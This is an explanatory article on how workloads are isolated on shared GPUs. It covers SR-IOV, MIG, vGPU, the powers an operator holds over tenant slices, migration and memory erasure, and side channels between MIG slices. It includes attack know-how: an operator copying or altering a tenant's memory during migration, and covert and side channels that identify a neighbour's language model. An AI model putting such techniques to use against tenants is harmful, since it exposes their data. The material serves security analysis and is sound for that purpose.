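# Isolation of tenant workloads on shared AI accelerators, and the trust placed in whoever controls the device

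## What is a slice of an AI accelerator, and who controls it?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large, repetitive calculations of machine learning. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA or AMD. The accelerator sits inside a server, has its own fast memory, and receives work from the server's main processor, the CPU. Because one device can cost tens of thousands of dollars, cloud companies, universities and other operators often let several customers, teams or services use it at the same time. Each user is a tenant, and its share of the device is a slice. The controller is the software, firmware or organisation that can create, reset, reconfigure or remove slices. A tenant's model, inputs and results therefore pass through hardware that other tenants also use and that someone else manages.

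### Why operators share accelerators

An accelerator with a single user is often mostly idle. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) sampled the activity of 319 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in a university research cluster every tenth of a second. Over ten days in the autumn of 2024, jobs used 29% of the cluster's GPU computing capacity and 16% of its GPU memory. Half of the jobs used less than 5% of a GPU's compute units on average. Users still waited a median of nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several, because the scheduler gave out only whole GPUs. The usual monitoring tool does not show much of this waste, because it counts a GPU as busy whenever any program is running. A job on one of an A100's 108 compute units can therefore appear as 100% utilisation.

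Commercial services have a similar problem, but theirs arises because most models get few requests. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94% of the 779 models in Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace drew only 1.35% of the requests, yet tied up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. The paper's system can switch a GPU from one model to another between individual tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), and it cut the number of GPUs serving one group of models from 1,192 to 213. Popular models also leave capacity unused. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) reports that the arithmetic units were busy only about 6–11% of the time while serving two large open models, because quick replies require small batches and each step waits on memory.

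Alibaba runs the serving software for all of those models itself. Security is much harder when the parties sharing a device run their own code and have no reason to trust each other.

### The path of a job from the tenant to the device

A cloud tenant usually works in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. The virtual machine runs on a host, which consists of the server's operating system and the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and divides the CPU and memory among them. AMD's *Getting started with Virtualization* describes a typical Linux arrangement, in which a component called KVM turns the host's kernel into a hypervisor and a program called QEMU supplies the virtual machine's simulated devices.

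The operator prepares the server before any tenant arrives. On AMD hardware, the operator switches on several features in the server's firmware settings, listed in AMD's *Host Configuration*, and then loads a management driver on the host. That driver creates a virtual GPU, which the operator adds to the configuration of the tenant's virtual machine. The tenant starts the machine, installs AMD's ordinary GPU driver inside it, and sees what looks like a GPU.

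To run a job, the tenant's program calls a GPU library, which passes the request to the driver inside the virtual machine. The driver places commands and data in the virtual machine's memory and writes to the device's control registers. Those writes go straight to the device because the host has mapped the registers into the virtual machine's address space. The hypervisor intervenes only for certain sensitive operations, mainly changes to the device's bus configuration. The device fetches the commands and data through direct memory access (DMA), which lets it read and write the server's memory without the CPU copying each byte. The compute units do their work in the accelerator's own memory, and the device writes the results back by DMA and signals that it has finished.

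DMA makes this fast, but it is also the main danger. A device with free access to the server's memory could read the host's secrets or another tenant's data. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, which covers the framework for handing devices to virtual machines, ranks DMA as by far the most critical point for security. The usual defence is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the server's memory a device can reach. The tenant's driver uses addresses that are meaningful only inside its virtual machine, and the IOMMU translates them into the server's real addresses using tables that the host fills in. If the tables have no entry for an address, the device cannot reach it.

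This protection has gaps, some of which matter a good deal for shared accelerators. The IOMMU can control only traffic that passes through it. Red Hat's *Hardware Considerations for Implementing SR-IOV* warns that parts of one device may exchange data directly, bypassing the IOMMU, unless the hardware supports Access Control Services. Linux therefore groups devices it cannot reliably isolate from each other, and treats each group as the smallest unit it can safely hand over. A footnote in the Linux kernel documentation adds that safety depends on the device being "well behaved", since a device with several functions may have back doors between them.

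The IOMMU also does not cover the accelerator's own memory, which holds a model's weights while the model runs. The GPU's internal memory management unit has to keep tenants apart there, and according to Open-IOV's *Virtual I/O Internals*, a small processor embedded in the GPU programs that unit. The host writes the IOMMU's tables, which protect the host and other tenants from a tenant's device but do not protect the tenant from the host.

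### SR-IOV, physical functions and virtual functions

Accelerators usually connect to the server through PCI Express, the standard link between a CPU and its add-on devices. A PCI Express device normally appears as one device with one driver. SR-IOV (Single Root I/O Virtualization), an extension of the standard, lets one device appear as several.

The device's full-featured interface is its physical function (PF), which Red Hat describes as having "full configuration and control" of the device. A virtual function (VF) is an interface to the same device that can move data but has only a minimum of configuration settings. The Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Express I/O Virtualization Howto* (2009) explains that each VF has its own identifier on the bus and its own set of registers. The IOMMU uses the identifier to tell one VF's traffic from another's, so the host can give each VF to a different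 virtual machine.

Only the PF's side decides the number of VFs. On Linux, either the PF's driver creates them or an administrator writes the desired number into a settings file on the host, where writing zero removes them all. The PF's role continues after set-up. AMD's PF driver, *GIM*, schedules the GPU among the VFs, detects a VF that has hung, and resets it.

SR-IOV determines how tenants reach the device but not how they divide the chip behind it, so a customer who knows only that a cloud uses SR-IOV knows very little about what its tenants share. AMD's products differ widely in how they divide the chip. According to AMD's *GPU Partitioning*, up to 12 VFs on the Radeon Pro V710 take turns using the entire GPU. The Instinct MI300X can instead give each of eight VFs one of its eight compute chiplets (small chips that together make up the processor), but AMD still labels that mode a preview,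 and by default a single VF has the whole GPU. The older MI210 supports only one VF.

### Four ways to share a device

Time-slicing, the simplest method, runs one program on the GPU for a short interval, then the next. It is common in Kubernetes, a system that places programs on the machines of a cluster. The programs run in containers, packages that share the host's kernel instead of each having its own operating system. An administrator can configure one GPU to count as, say, four replicas, which Kubernetes assigns to different containers. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that replicas have no memory isolation or fault isolation from each other, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning about memory and compute. Requesting two replicas does not give a container twice the computing time, because the GPU divides its time equally among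 all running processes.

The warning about memory most plausibly means that the replicas have no reserved amount of memory and no protection from a neighbour's crash. One program still cannot normally read another's data just by naming its address, because each GPU context, the counterpart of a process on a CPU, has its own address space, according to NVIDIA's user guide to Multi-Instance GPU (2025). Some operators add limits in software. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) describes tools that intercept a program's calls to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, and enforce quotas on memory and compute. These limits stop working if the intercepting software fails.

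Other methods divide the hardware itself. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation, gives each slice its own compute units, cache and memory channels. The 40 GB A100 has eight equal portions of memory and seven of compute, which an administrator groups into at most seven GPU instances, choosing from a fixed set of combinations. The smallest instance has one portion of each. Each instance has a separate path through the memory system, so a tenant that saturates its own memory channels should not slow the others. Isolation under MIG can be weaker than this, because an administrator can split a GPU instance further into compute instances, which have their own compute units but share the GPU instance's memory and data-copying engines.

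AMD divides a GPU's compute along chiplet boundaries. The MI300X can appear as one GPU or as eight, with one chiplet each, and a separate setting divides its memory. The finest combination that AMD supports without virtual machines has eight compute partitions and four memory partitions, so two compute partitions share each memory partition. This separates memory less strictly than MIG, which gives each GPU instance its own memory channels.

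VFs, the third method, can be layered on either kind of division, as in the V710 and the MI300X. The fourth method is the vGPU, a virtual GPU that software on the host manages and presents to a virtual machine. In NVIDIA's version, that software is the Virtual GPU Manager, which runs in the hypervisor. Each NVIDIA vGPU gets a fixed amount of memory, which stays reserved until the vGPU is destroyed. The vGPUs may take turns computing on the whole GPU, or each may have its own MIG instance. Two recent server cards also let several vGPUs take turns within one MIG instance.

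NVIDIA says that even its time-sliced vGPUs have strong memory and fault isolation in hardware, but that time-sliced replicas in Kubernetes do not. A tenant can therefore infer little about the safety of its data from the term "time-slicing" alone, and how memory is handled matters more.

| Method | What it divides | What stays shared | Who holds the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing between containers | Time on the compute units | Memory capacity, caches, memory bandwidth, the host's GPU driver | The cluster administrator, and root on the host |
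| Hardware division: MIG | Compute units, cache, memory and memory channels | The chip's link to the server; the host's driver, if tenants use containers; memory and engines between compute instances of one GPU instance | The administrator of whichever system holds the whole GPU, or users to whom that administrator delegates |
| Hardware division: AMD compute partitions | Compute chiplets, with memory under a separate setting | Any memory partition that serves several compute partitions; the host's driver, if there are no virtual machines | The host's administrator, through AMD's management tool |
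| Virtual functions | Access to the device; behind it, chiplets (MI300X) or time (V710) | The device's firmware and PF; on the V710, all compute hardware as well | The PF driver, and whoever administers the host |
| vGPU | Memory, together with either time or MIG instances | Compute units and engines, if vGPUs take turns; the manager software | The Virtual GPU Manager, and root on the hypervisor's host |

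### Who the controller can be

The PF driver controls AMD's VFs, as does anyone who can replace that driver or send it commands. Many shared accelerators are not controlled by such a driver.

On a container host, the controller is root, the account with full administrative rights. *PAGE404* (2026), a study of attacks on GPU isolation, describes a set-up where each tenant has a container and a MIG slice, but all the containers share one copy of NVIDIA's kernel driver. The study treats this as the strongest separation available on servers with ARM processors, where NVIDIA does not support vGPU. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations*, only a privileged administrator can switch MIG on or off, but the administrator can change file permissions to let ordinary users create and destroy instances. Cluster software can also control instance creation. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)*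 documents a feature that lets the scheduler allocate MIG slices that are created on demand. An attacker who takes over the scheduler may therefore not need to take over the host.

Control can also be layered. Under NVIDIA's *Host MIG Provisioning*, only root on the hypervisor's host can create GPU instances for vGPUs that use MIG, but a tenant may rearrange the compute instances inside its own GPU instance. If the operator passes an entire GPU through to one virtual machine, the tenant can turn on MIG and create slices for its own users. The tenant then controls those users' slices but is still subject to the host.

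Open-IOV contrasts designs in which host software keeps the tenants' memory apart with SR-IOV designs, in which the device's firmware does so. The host's driver, the firmware or both may handle scheduling. A tenant with a VF therefore relies on the manufacturer's code, which it probably cannot inspect. *Topology-Aware Virtualization over Inter-Core Connected Neural Processing Units* (2025) points out that when a separate server process carries out programs' GPU calls, that process has to keep the tenants apart.

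Some cloud companies move management work from the server's CPU to an infrastructure card, a small computer in the same server with its own processor and firmware. Amazon's Nitro cards are an example. If such a card administers the accelerators, root on the host no longer has ultimate control over them, and the tenant depends on the card's firmware and whoever can update it.

### Isolation from whom, and of what

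Isolation can mean protecting tenants from each other while the controller behaves as it should, or protecting a tenant from the controller itself, in case the operator is hostile or an intruder has taken over. Neither protection implies the other. A customer who rents a whole GPU has no neighbours on it but may still be fully exposed to the host. A MIG slice can keep neighbours out of a tenant's memory, but it doesn't protect the tenant from the administrator who created the slice. Confidential computing is a set of hardware protections intended to defend a tenant against whoever controls the host.

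Both questions apply to three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody else can learn the tenant's data, such as model weights, prompts or outputs. A neighbour might breach it by reading leftover memory or through a side channel, which leaks data through a physical effect of the computation, such as its timing. A controller might read the slice directly, if the design allows it. Integrity means that nobody else can change the tenant's data, code or results without the tenant noticing. A neighbour that corrupts a few weights violates it, and so does a controller that swaps in a different model. Availability means that the tenant gets the computing power it was due. A neighbour that uses more than its share can slow a job down, and a controller can reset or delete the slice.

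Manufacturers' isolation claims cover fewer of these properties, and fewer adversaries, than they seem to. In its introduction to MIG, NVIDIA promises cloud companies that one client cannot affect the work or scheduling of another, citing predictable speed and fault containment. These promises mostly concern availability, and they cover only interference from other tenants. AMD describes the isolation of both its time-shared and its chiplet-based partitions as "strong" but does not name an adversary.

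No accelerator design can guarantee a tenant availability, because whoever runs the server can always turn it off. Designs can do more for confidentiality and integrity, since encryption may stop an operator from reading a tenant's model and a signed measurement may reveal that someone has tampered with it. If the operator cuts off service, the tenant's only remedies are a contract and a second supplier.

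## What can the controller do to a tenant's slice?

The controller can always take a slice away from its tenant, but whether it can read the slice depends on the device's design. Alex Williamson, an engineer at Red Hat, drew this distinction in February 2020 when he proposed that Linux's VFIO framework let ordinary programs run a physical function (PF). In *vfio/pci*, Williamson (2020) explained that a virtual function (VF) is never fully independent of the PF's driver. A PF can deny service to all of its VFs by resetting itself, but its power to inspect or alter their data varies between SR-IOV implementations. In a code comment, archived as DPDK's *vfio/pci*, Williamson added that a PF often has more direct ways to cut off a VF or to reach the data passing through it.

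The public source code of two drivers, AMD's GIM and Intel's Xe, shows in fair detail what the controller can do to a tenant's slice. AMD released GIM as open source in April 2025, at first only for the MI300X, according to Slashdot's *AMD Publishes Open-Source GIM Driver For GPU Virtualization, Radeon 'In The Roadmap'*. A tenant can study the published code to learn what the driver should do, but can't tell from it whether the operator is running that code or an altered copy.

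### Creating a VF and giving it resources

According to AMD, the operator can set the number of VFs on AMD hardware with AMD SMI, a management tool that now comes with the PF driver. The tool's manual (AMD, 2025) also lists commands that change how a GPU divides its memory and compute, limit its power and reset it. The operator needs administrator rights on the host to use them, and the tenant takes no part in any of these operations.

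Intel's driver offers finer control over each VF. The Linux kernel (2025) documentation lists its settings, which appear on the host as files belonging to the PF. One file sets how much graphics memory a VF gets. On hardware that supports it, the operator can set the amount before creating the VFs or change it later. If the operator doesn't set an amount, the PF driver divides the memory itself.

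When VFs take turns on a GPU, other settings control how they share its computing time. The execution quantum is the length of a VF's turn, in milliseconds. The preemption timeout limits how long a VF may take to give up the GPU when its turn ends. A priority setting determines whether an idle VF still gets its turn, and whether a VF with waiting work can go next. The operator can change all of these settings while tenants' jobs are running.

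The operator can greatly reduce a tenant's share of the GPU by changing its VF's quantum. Suppose two busy VFs each have a quantum of 20 milliseconds, so each gets half of the GPU. If the operator cuts one quantum to 1 millisecond, that VF's share falls to 1/21, or just under 5%, ignoring switching time. The tenant still has the same virtual device with the same amount of memory, and sees only that its job has become slow. The quantum and the timeout both default to zero, which means unlimited, so if nobody sets a limit, one tenant's very long computation might also hold up the others.

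Some controls affect every tenant on the device. The sample output in AMD's manual shows an MI300X whose power limit can be set from 100 to 750 watts. An operator that chose 100 watts would slow down all the VFs, and a tenant could not easily tell this from a problem with its own software.

Mistakes in dividing memory are more serious, because they can expose data. If a PF driver gave the same region to two VFs, each tenant could read and overwrite the other's model. AMD's tool has an error for overlapping memory allocations, so AMD's software evidently checks for this. On Intel's GPUs, the PF driver sends the allocation to the device's firmware, which can reject it. A hostile PF driver could leave out its own checks, and the tenants would then depend on the firmware to catch the overlap.

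An operator could also put GPUs belonging to different tenants in a group that shares memory. AMD SMI can create such groups from two, four or eight linked GPUs. According to the manual, the command works only when no virtual machine is running. This restriction helps prevent accidents but offers less protection against a hostile operator, who can set up the group before the tenants arrive and may be able to remove the check from the host's software.

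### Assigning the VF and running work on it

The host next attaches the new VF to a virtual machine. At this stage, a hostile host could, without help from the PF driver, attach the VF to the wrong machine or give the tenant a simulated GPU that passes every command and all data through the host's own software.

When the tenant's machine starts, its driver exchanges set-up messages with the PF driver in what AMD calls a handshake. After that, the PF driver does not handle the tenant's commands or data, but it still controls when the VF runs. On a time-shared AMD GPU, GIM switches the GPU from one VF to another, which AMD calls a world switch.

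A world switch can fail at any of several steps, and AMD's error list has separate entries for failures to idle the GPU, save its state, load the next state and start it running. Most of these failures would leave a VF hung or waiting. An error in the saved state could do more damage, since a job that resumes with the wrong register values may produce wrong results without warning.

The controller can also learn about a tenant without reading its memory. AMD SMI can display a VF's scheduling record and firmware versions, as well as clock speeds and video and image decoder activity for each part of the GPU assigned to it. An operator needs some of this information to run the service, but the data may also reveal when a tenant is busy or idle and perhaps what type of work it does.

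### Pausing and resetting

Intel's PF driver can halt a single VF in two ways. It can send a pause command to the GPU's firmware, which keeps the VF's state so that the job can continue later. It can also stop the VF, which, according to the Linux kernel documentation, immediately ends all of the VF's work on the GPU and prevents the VF from running again until someone resets it. Intel provides the stop command for VFs that misbehave, for example by causing too many errors. The operator issues it by writing to one file on the host, and can do so even when the tenant has done nothing wrong.

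GIM automatically resets hung VFs, which protects the other tenants on the device, but its detector has to distinguish stuck jobs from slow ones. If the detector's time limits are too short, a tenant could lose an unusually long computation to an unintended reset.

Resetting one VF returns it to its initial state and, if the reset works properly, doesn't affect the others. The VF still exists afterward but may not be ready for use. On Intel's GPUs, according to comments in Intel's driver source, the firmware notifies the PF driver when the reset is complete, and the PF driver must then resend the VF's resource settings. The tenant therefore needs the controller's cooperation to resume work. Resets can also fail. AMD's tool records failed VF resets as a separate event, and the operator may then have to reset the whole GPU.

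Resetting the PF interrupts every VF on the device, because they all depend on it. Programs cannot resume where they left off after such a reset. AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* explains that programs have to reopen the device, reallocate its memory, rebuild their queues and reload their code.

Switching off SR-IOV removes every VF, so each virtual machine loses its device until the operator creates and assigns new VFs. On Intel's GPUs, this step also cancels every VF's memory allocation. Maintenance can switch off SR-IOV as a side effect. Colberg (2026), in *rust*, proposed a setting for Linux drivers that switches off SR-IOV whenever the PF's driver detaches from the device. This is a safety measure, because a VF's driver may rely on data that belongs to the PF's driver and would crash or misbehave if that data disappeared. However, an operator who replaces a PF driver that uses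 this setting destroys every tenant's VF.

AMD warns operators that resetting one GPU may also affect the other GPUs linked to it. AMD connects GPUs within a server by a link called XGMI, and calls a group of linked GPUs a hive. A reset may require the link to shut down, and GPUs that were exchanging data may have timeouts or errors. AMD therefore recommends giving a whole hive to one workload where possible. It also recommends testing whether a reset that starts inside a tenant's virtual machine can affect the host or other tenants, since this depends on the server's firmware and wiring.

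### What a reset costs the tenants

The loss from a reset depends mainly on how often tenants save their work. Suppose that n tenants share a device, each saves a checkpoint (a copy of its progress) every T hours, and each needs R hours to restart. A reset at a random moment falls, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Each tenant then has to repeat T/2 hours of work and spend R hours restarting, so the expected total loss is

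n × (T/2 + R) tenant-hours.

With eight tenants, hourly checkpoints and a ten-minute restart, each tenant loses 40 minutes when the whole device is reset, a total of 5 hours 20 minutes across all eight. Resetting only the hung VF would lose 40 minutes. If resetting one GPU disrupted a hive of eight such GPUs, with 64 tenants among them, the total loss would be nearly 43 tenant-hours.

The formula assumes that all the tenants are busy, they can all restart at once, and their checkpoints survive. A checkpoint in GPU memory would probably be lost in the reset, so the tenant has to keep it in the server's memory or in storage. A service that only answers requests has little progress to lose, because it can load the same model again. Its T is close to zero, so it loses roughly R plus any requests in progress.

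A hostile controller could time a reset for just before a checkpoint, when each tenant would lose nearly T + R. In this example, that is almost 9 hours 20 minutes across the eight tenants. The controller could also reset the device every hour. These tenants need 70 minutes after a reset to restart and reach their next checkpoint, so they would never save any progress.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in each reset but take time themselves. Suppose a tenant writes a checkpoint every T hours, each checkpoint takes c hours, and recovering from a reset takes R hours. If resets occur at random, on average once every m hours, the tenant loses about c/T + (T/2 + R)/m of its time. This loss is smallest when T = √(2cm), which is about 2 hours 20 minutes if a checkpoint takes one minute and resets average one a week. The calculation helps a tenant plan for faults, but not for an operator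 who deliberately resets the device.

### Moving a VF to another server

Operators often need to move a virtual machine to another server, for example to repair the first one. If the machine uses a GPU, the operator has to move the contents of its slice as well. Intel's migration code shows in detail how a PF driver can copy everything a tenant has on the device. Winiarski (2025), in *vfio/xe*, set out the design, and an earlier version of the code that copies the graphics memory is in Winiarski, in *drm/xe/pf*. Together with the comments in Intel's driver, they give this sequence:

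1. The software that manages virtual machines on the host stops the tenant's machine, and the PF driver sends the firmware a command to pause the VF.
2. The PF driver collects the firmware's record of the VF's work, the VF's entries in a GPU-wide address table and the contents of its control registers.
3. The PF driver copies the graphics memory in chunks of up to 512 MB. For each chunk, it sets aside a buffer in the server's main memory, starts a copy on the GPU, waits up to five seconds for the copy to finish and puts the result in a queue. A VF with 12 GB of graphics memory needs 24 chunks.
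4. The management software reads the queue through VFIO and sends the data to the new server, along with the GPU's model and revision, which show whether the new GPU is compatible.
5. The PF driver on the new server prepares a new or freshly reset VF, gives it resources and pauses it. It then writes the saved graphics memory and registers into the VF, and the firmware loads the record of the VF's work.
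6. When the virtual machine resumes, the firmware holds back the VF's work and sends an interrupt to the tenant's driver. The VF may have a different range in the GPU-wide address table, so the tenant's driver has to correct every address that refers to the old range.
7. The tenant's driver notifies the firmware that the corrections are complete, and the firmware lets the VF run.

Migrating a tenant's machine that uses a current Intel GPU puts it out of service for longer than many other migrations would. Management software can usually copy most of a machine's ordinary memory while the machine runs, then copy again only the parts that changed. Intel's current GPUs can't record which parts of their memory have changed, so the virtual function (VF) has to stay paused during the whole copy. Sending 12 GB over a network connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about ten seconds, even at full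 speed. The migration can also fail at the end if the tenant's driver can't correct the addresses, in which case the driver marks the device as unusable.

The consequences for confidentiality are greater. After step 3, the host's memory holds a full copy of the tenant's graphics memory, which may include model weights, prompts and partly finished results. Winiarski's patch doesn't encrypt the copy, so anyone who controls the host can read it. The operator could also make a copy without moving the machine, by pausing the VF, copying its memory and letting it continue on the same server. According to Intel's comments, the firmware sends the migration interrupt only after it has restored a saved VF, so a tenant whose operator only took a copy would probably notice at most a delay.

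The controller can change a tenant's data when it restores a VF. Before writing a saved chunk, the driver checks that it fits within the VF's memory, but the patch does not check that the contents match what left the original GPU. An operator could alter a model's weights while they are in the server's memory, or restore an old copy of the slice, which would undo some of the tenant's work. The tenant would get a migration interrupt, but could tell from it only that a restore took place, not what the controller restored.

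Migration requires something to read and write the slice, so this access is not a flaw in Intel's driver. However, Intel's design gives the job to software on the host and leaves the data readable by the host. A different design could have the device encrypt the data before it leaves, or deny the PF access to the VF's memory. AMD's list of firmware errors includes failures to export and import migration data, so firmware appears to do more of this work on at least some AMD GPUs. The list does not show whether the host can read what the firmware exports.

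### Erasing the memory before the next tenant

When a tenant leaves, its data remains in the slice's memory until something overwrites it. Cancelling a memory allocation, as Intel's driver does when the operator switches off SR-IOV, frees the space but does not by itself erase the contents. The departing tenant often can't erase them because it has already lost access, so the controller has to do it. AMD SMI has a command for Instinct GPUs that clears the memory of a single VF.

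The duty to clear memory is easy to misunderstand, as an exchange between AMD engineers shows. Ding (2017), in *drm/amdgpu*, proposed that the driver inside a virtual machine stop clearing a block of display memory before using it, because clearing was slow on some systems and the host's driver already cleared the VF's memory during the handshake. Christian König objected that these were separate tasks. The host's clearing keeps one tenant's data from the next, but a virtual machine may reuse its own memory many times after the handshake. König recalled that the driver had begun clearing this memory after remnants of a start-up image appeared on a text screen. Ding accepted the point.

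In the design Ding described, the driver in the new virtual machine sent a request to the host each time it loaded, and the host then cleared the memory. The previous tenant's data could therefore stay in the slice while it was empty, and a PF driver with access to the memory could read it during that time. If only this request triggered erasure, a new tenant with a modified driver might have skipped it and looked for leftover data. Erasing a slice as soon as its tenant leaves avoids both problems and takes the same amount of time. An operator can also erase the slice again before the next tenant arrives, in case it was used for something else in between.

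A tenant can overwrite its own memory before it leaves, and a careful one probably should, but it cannot do so if the controller stops the VF or a fault hangs it first. The tenant also cannot reach copies elsewhere. A migration leaves data in the host's memory and on the original GPU, and clearing the new VF affects neither of them.

Incomplete erasure is hard to detect. A clearing command might miss part of the memory without reporting an error, perhaps because the driver has the wrong size for the VF. The old tenant can no longer read the memory, and the new one may never examine memory that it hasn't written to. An operator can test for this by filling a VF's memory with a known pattern, clearing it, assigning the VF to a test machine and searching for the pattern. This test can reveal faulty software, but it can't show whether a hostile operator copied a tenant's data before erasing it.

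### Which powers come from SR-IOV

The controller's strongest powers over availability come from SR-IOV or the standard reset functions of PCI Express, while almost all of its power over data depends on the manufacturer's decisions. In the table below, "SR-IOV" marks a power that any operator of an SR-IOV device can expect to have, and "design" marks one that depends on the product.

| Power | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Where it comes from |
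|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create VFs, or remove them all by switching off SR-IOV | No direct effect, but leftover data may remain | Unsaved work is lost | All tenants lose their devices | SR-IOV |
| Reset the PF | No direct effect | Unsaved work is lost | All tenants stop, and linked GPUs may be affected | SR-IOV; the effect on linked GPUs is design |
| Reset one VF | No direct effect | Unsaved work is lost | One tenant stops | SR-IOV; automatic resets after a hang are design (AMD GIM) |
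| Divide the GPU's memory | Overlapping regions could expose data | Overlapping regions could let tenants overwrite each other | A small share may be too little for the job | Design |
| Set the length and order of turns, or stop a VF | No direct effect | No direct effect, unless a switch restores the wrong state | One tenant slows down or stops | Design (Intel Xe; GIM also schedules VFs) |
| Limit the GPU's power | No direct effect | No direct effect | All tenants slow down | Design (AMD) |
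| Observe a VF's activity | Reveals when and how the tenant works | None | None | Design (AMD) |
| Save a VF's memory | The host gets a readable copy | None | The tenant waits during the copy | Design (Intel Xe) |
| Restore a VF's memory | None | The host can alter the data or bring back an old copy | The tenant waits, and recovery may fail | Design (Intel Xe) |
| Clear a VF's memory | Protects the old tenant, if it works | Destroys data if used during a job | The job fails if used too early | Design (AMD) |

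A customer comparing two clouds should ask whether the operator's software can save a slice, who can read the saved copy, and when the operator erases the memory.

### Linux's VF token

Williamson's 2020 proposal left the PF with all of these powers and addressed the risk that someone untrusted might come to hold them. The PF's driver had normally been part of the host's kernel, which already controls the whole server, so depending on it added little risk for a VF's user. Developers of DPDK, a toolkit for fast network processing, wanted to run PFs from ordinary programs instead. An administrator might then give the PF to one tenant's virtual machine and a VF to another's, and expect the two to be isolated. But the tenant with the PF could cut off the other tenant and, on some devices, read its data.

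The VF token is a shared secret that the Linux kernel requires before opening certain devices. It is a UUID, a 128-bit identifier that programs usually generate at random. Before choosing this design, Williamson considered using the IOMMU's groups, which Linux already used to keep closely related devices together. That would have forced the PF's driver and the VF's driver to share the same view of the server's memory, a much closer connection than they needed.

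When VFIO takes control of a PF, the kernel gives the PF a random token that no program can read. The program that runs the PF can replace this with its own token, but only while nobody is using the VFs. To open a VF, a program must supply the same token along with the device's name; otherwise the kernel refuses access. Once a VF is in use, a program also needs the current token to open the PF. An operator can therefore restart a crashed PF program while tenants continue to use their VFs, but an unrelated program can't take its place.

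The random starting value makes the arrangement safe by default. An older program that doesn't support tokens can't open a VF whose PF belongs to another program, so it can't depend on that program by accident. Kevin Tian, an Intel engineer who reviewed the patch, pointed out the drawback that nobody can use the VFs if the PF's program fails to set a token. Tian also suggested generating a new random token whenever an administrator switches SR-IOV off and on again, so that one user's token doesn't carry over to the next.

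The token only shows that the two programs have agreed to work together. It does not encrypt data or restrict what the PF can do after the VF opens. A PF program with the right token can still reset the device and, if the hardware allows it, read the VF's memory. The token does not have to be secret either. Williamson expected some virtual machine software to generate a private token, but thought that a set of cooperating network programs might reasonably use one that everybody knew.

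A cloud tenant would usually not handle the token. The host's virtual machine software opens the VF and supplies the token, so the agreement is between two pieces of the operator's software. An administrator can also bypass this arrangement by attaching a VF to a different driver. Williamson explained in the revised proposal that Linux treats this as a decision to trust the device and only records it in the system log.

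The token matters even less on most shared accelerators, because it applies only when VFIO runs both the PF and the VF. AMD's GIM and Intel's Xe are ordinary kernel drivers on the host, and Williamson left that arrangement unchanged. A tenant with a VF on one of those GPUs gets no token check and has to trust the host's kernel and anyone who can replace the PF driver in it.

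## If the controller behaves, how well are tenants kept apart?

If an operator gives each tenant separate memory, clears that memory between tenants and never looks inside a slice, a neighbour has no direct way to read a tenant's data. It can still learn a good deal about what the tenant is doing, because the slices of a device always share some parts, and a tenant that uses a shared part can slightly slow down the others. Researchers have used these delays to identify the language model in a neighbouring MIG slice, count the tokens in its answers, and recognise the websites open on a neighbour's virtual desktop.

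### How contention becomes a signal

The attacker rents a slice and repeats one small operation, such as a read from memory, timing each repetition. The times hardly vary while the neighbour is idle. When the neighbour starts using a part that both slices share, some repetitions take longer, so the times form a rough record of the neighbour's activity.

A shared cache can leak a neighbour's activity even after the neighbour has stopped, whereas a shared link leaks only while both tenants are using it. The neighbour's data can push the attacker's data out of the cache, which makes the attacker's next read slow. Tenants who take turns on a GPU never compete for anything at the same instant, so an attacker can only look for traces that the neighbour left behind.

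To interpret the record, the attacker needs recordings of known activities to compare it with. Researchers usually make many such recordings, train a classifier on them and test it on new ones. They often report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's identifications that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Most of these tests are easier than a real attack, because the correct answer is always an activity the classifier was trained on. A private model that the attacker had never recorded would be harder to identify, though the attacker could still see when it was busy.

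A covert channel uses the same delays on purpose. A malicious program in the victim's slice, perhaps hidden in a software library, causes slowdowns in a pattern that encodes data, and an accomplice in another slice measures them. If the program sends r bits per second and the accomplice gets a fraction e of them wrong, the channel's capacity is

r × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

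With 5% errors, H(e) is about 0.29, so the channel carries information at about 71% of its raw speed. With 50% errors, the accomplice is only guessing, so the capacity is zero.

### Memory barriers between MIG slices

MIG divides the L2 cache, which otherwise serves the whole GPU, among the slices. NVIDIA says the Hopper version of MIG mitigates cache side channels. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) tested that claim on an H100, a Hopper GPU, and found a leak.

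The partition stops the usual kind of cache attack. Ordinary reads and writes in one slice never pushed another slice's data out of the cache. But when a program in any slice destroyed its GPU context, the GPU emptied the cache of every slice. Programs normally do this only when they finish, so an attacker would learn little from it.

The researchers then looked for subtler effects with NVIDIA's profiler, which counts a program's requests to the cache. In one slice they ran a program that did little except count upward. It normally made about 2,000 requests, but the profiler reported between 32,000 and 43,000 when a program in another slice repeatedly launched kernels (functions that run on the GPU) or freed, filled or copied memory. Nearly all of the extra requests were memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. NVIDIA's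 driver apparently issues barriers during these activities, and they affect the cache portions of all the slices.

A cloud tenant usually can't use the profiler, which needs special privileges, so the researchers looked for an effect on timing. Kernel launches in one slice slowed ordinary loads in another by about 0.6% on average, but individual measurements varied too much to be useful. A less common type of load, which seems to enforce a stricter order on memory operations, slowed by a similar amount, about 0.7%, but its times were steady enough for the researchers to tell clearly whether the other slice was launching kernels.

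As a covert channel, this effect had a capacity of up to 1.57 kilobits per second. The side channel is more worrying because the victim doesn't have to run malicious code. AI programs launch kernels frequently, and a single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000.

Different models launch kernels in different rhythms. Gu and colleagues recorded each of 20 public language models 300 times, for three seconds at a time, with varying prompts. Their classifier identified the model with an F1 score of 94.28%. When a program searched one of five social networks, the same method identified which one with an F1 score of 98.4%.

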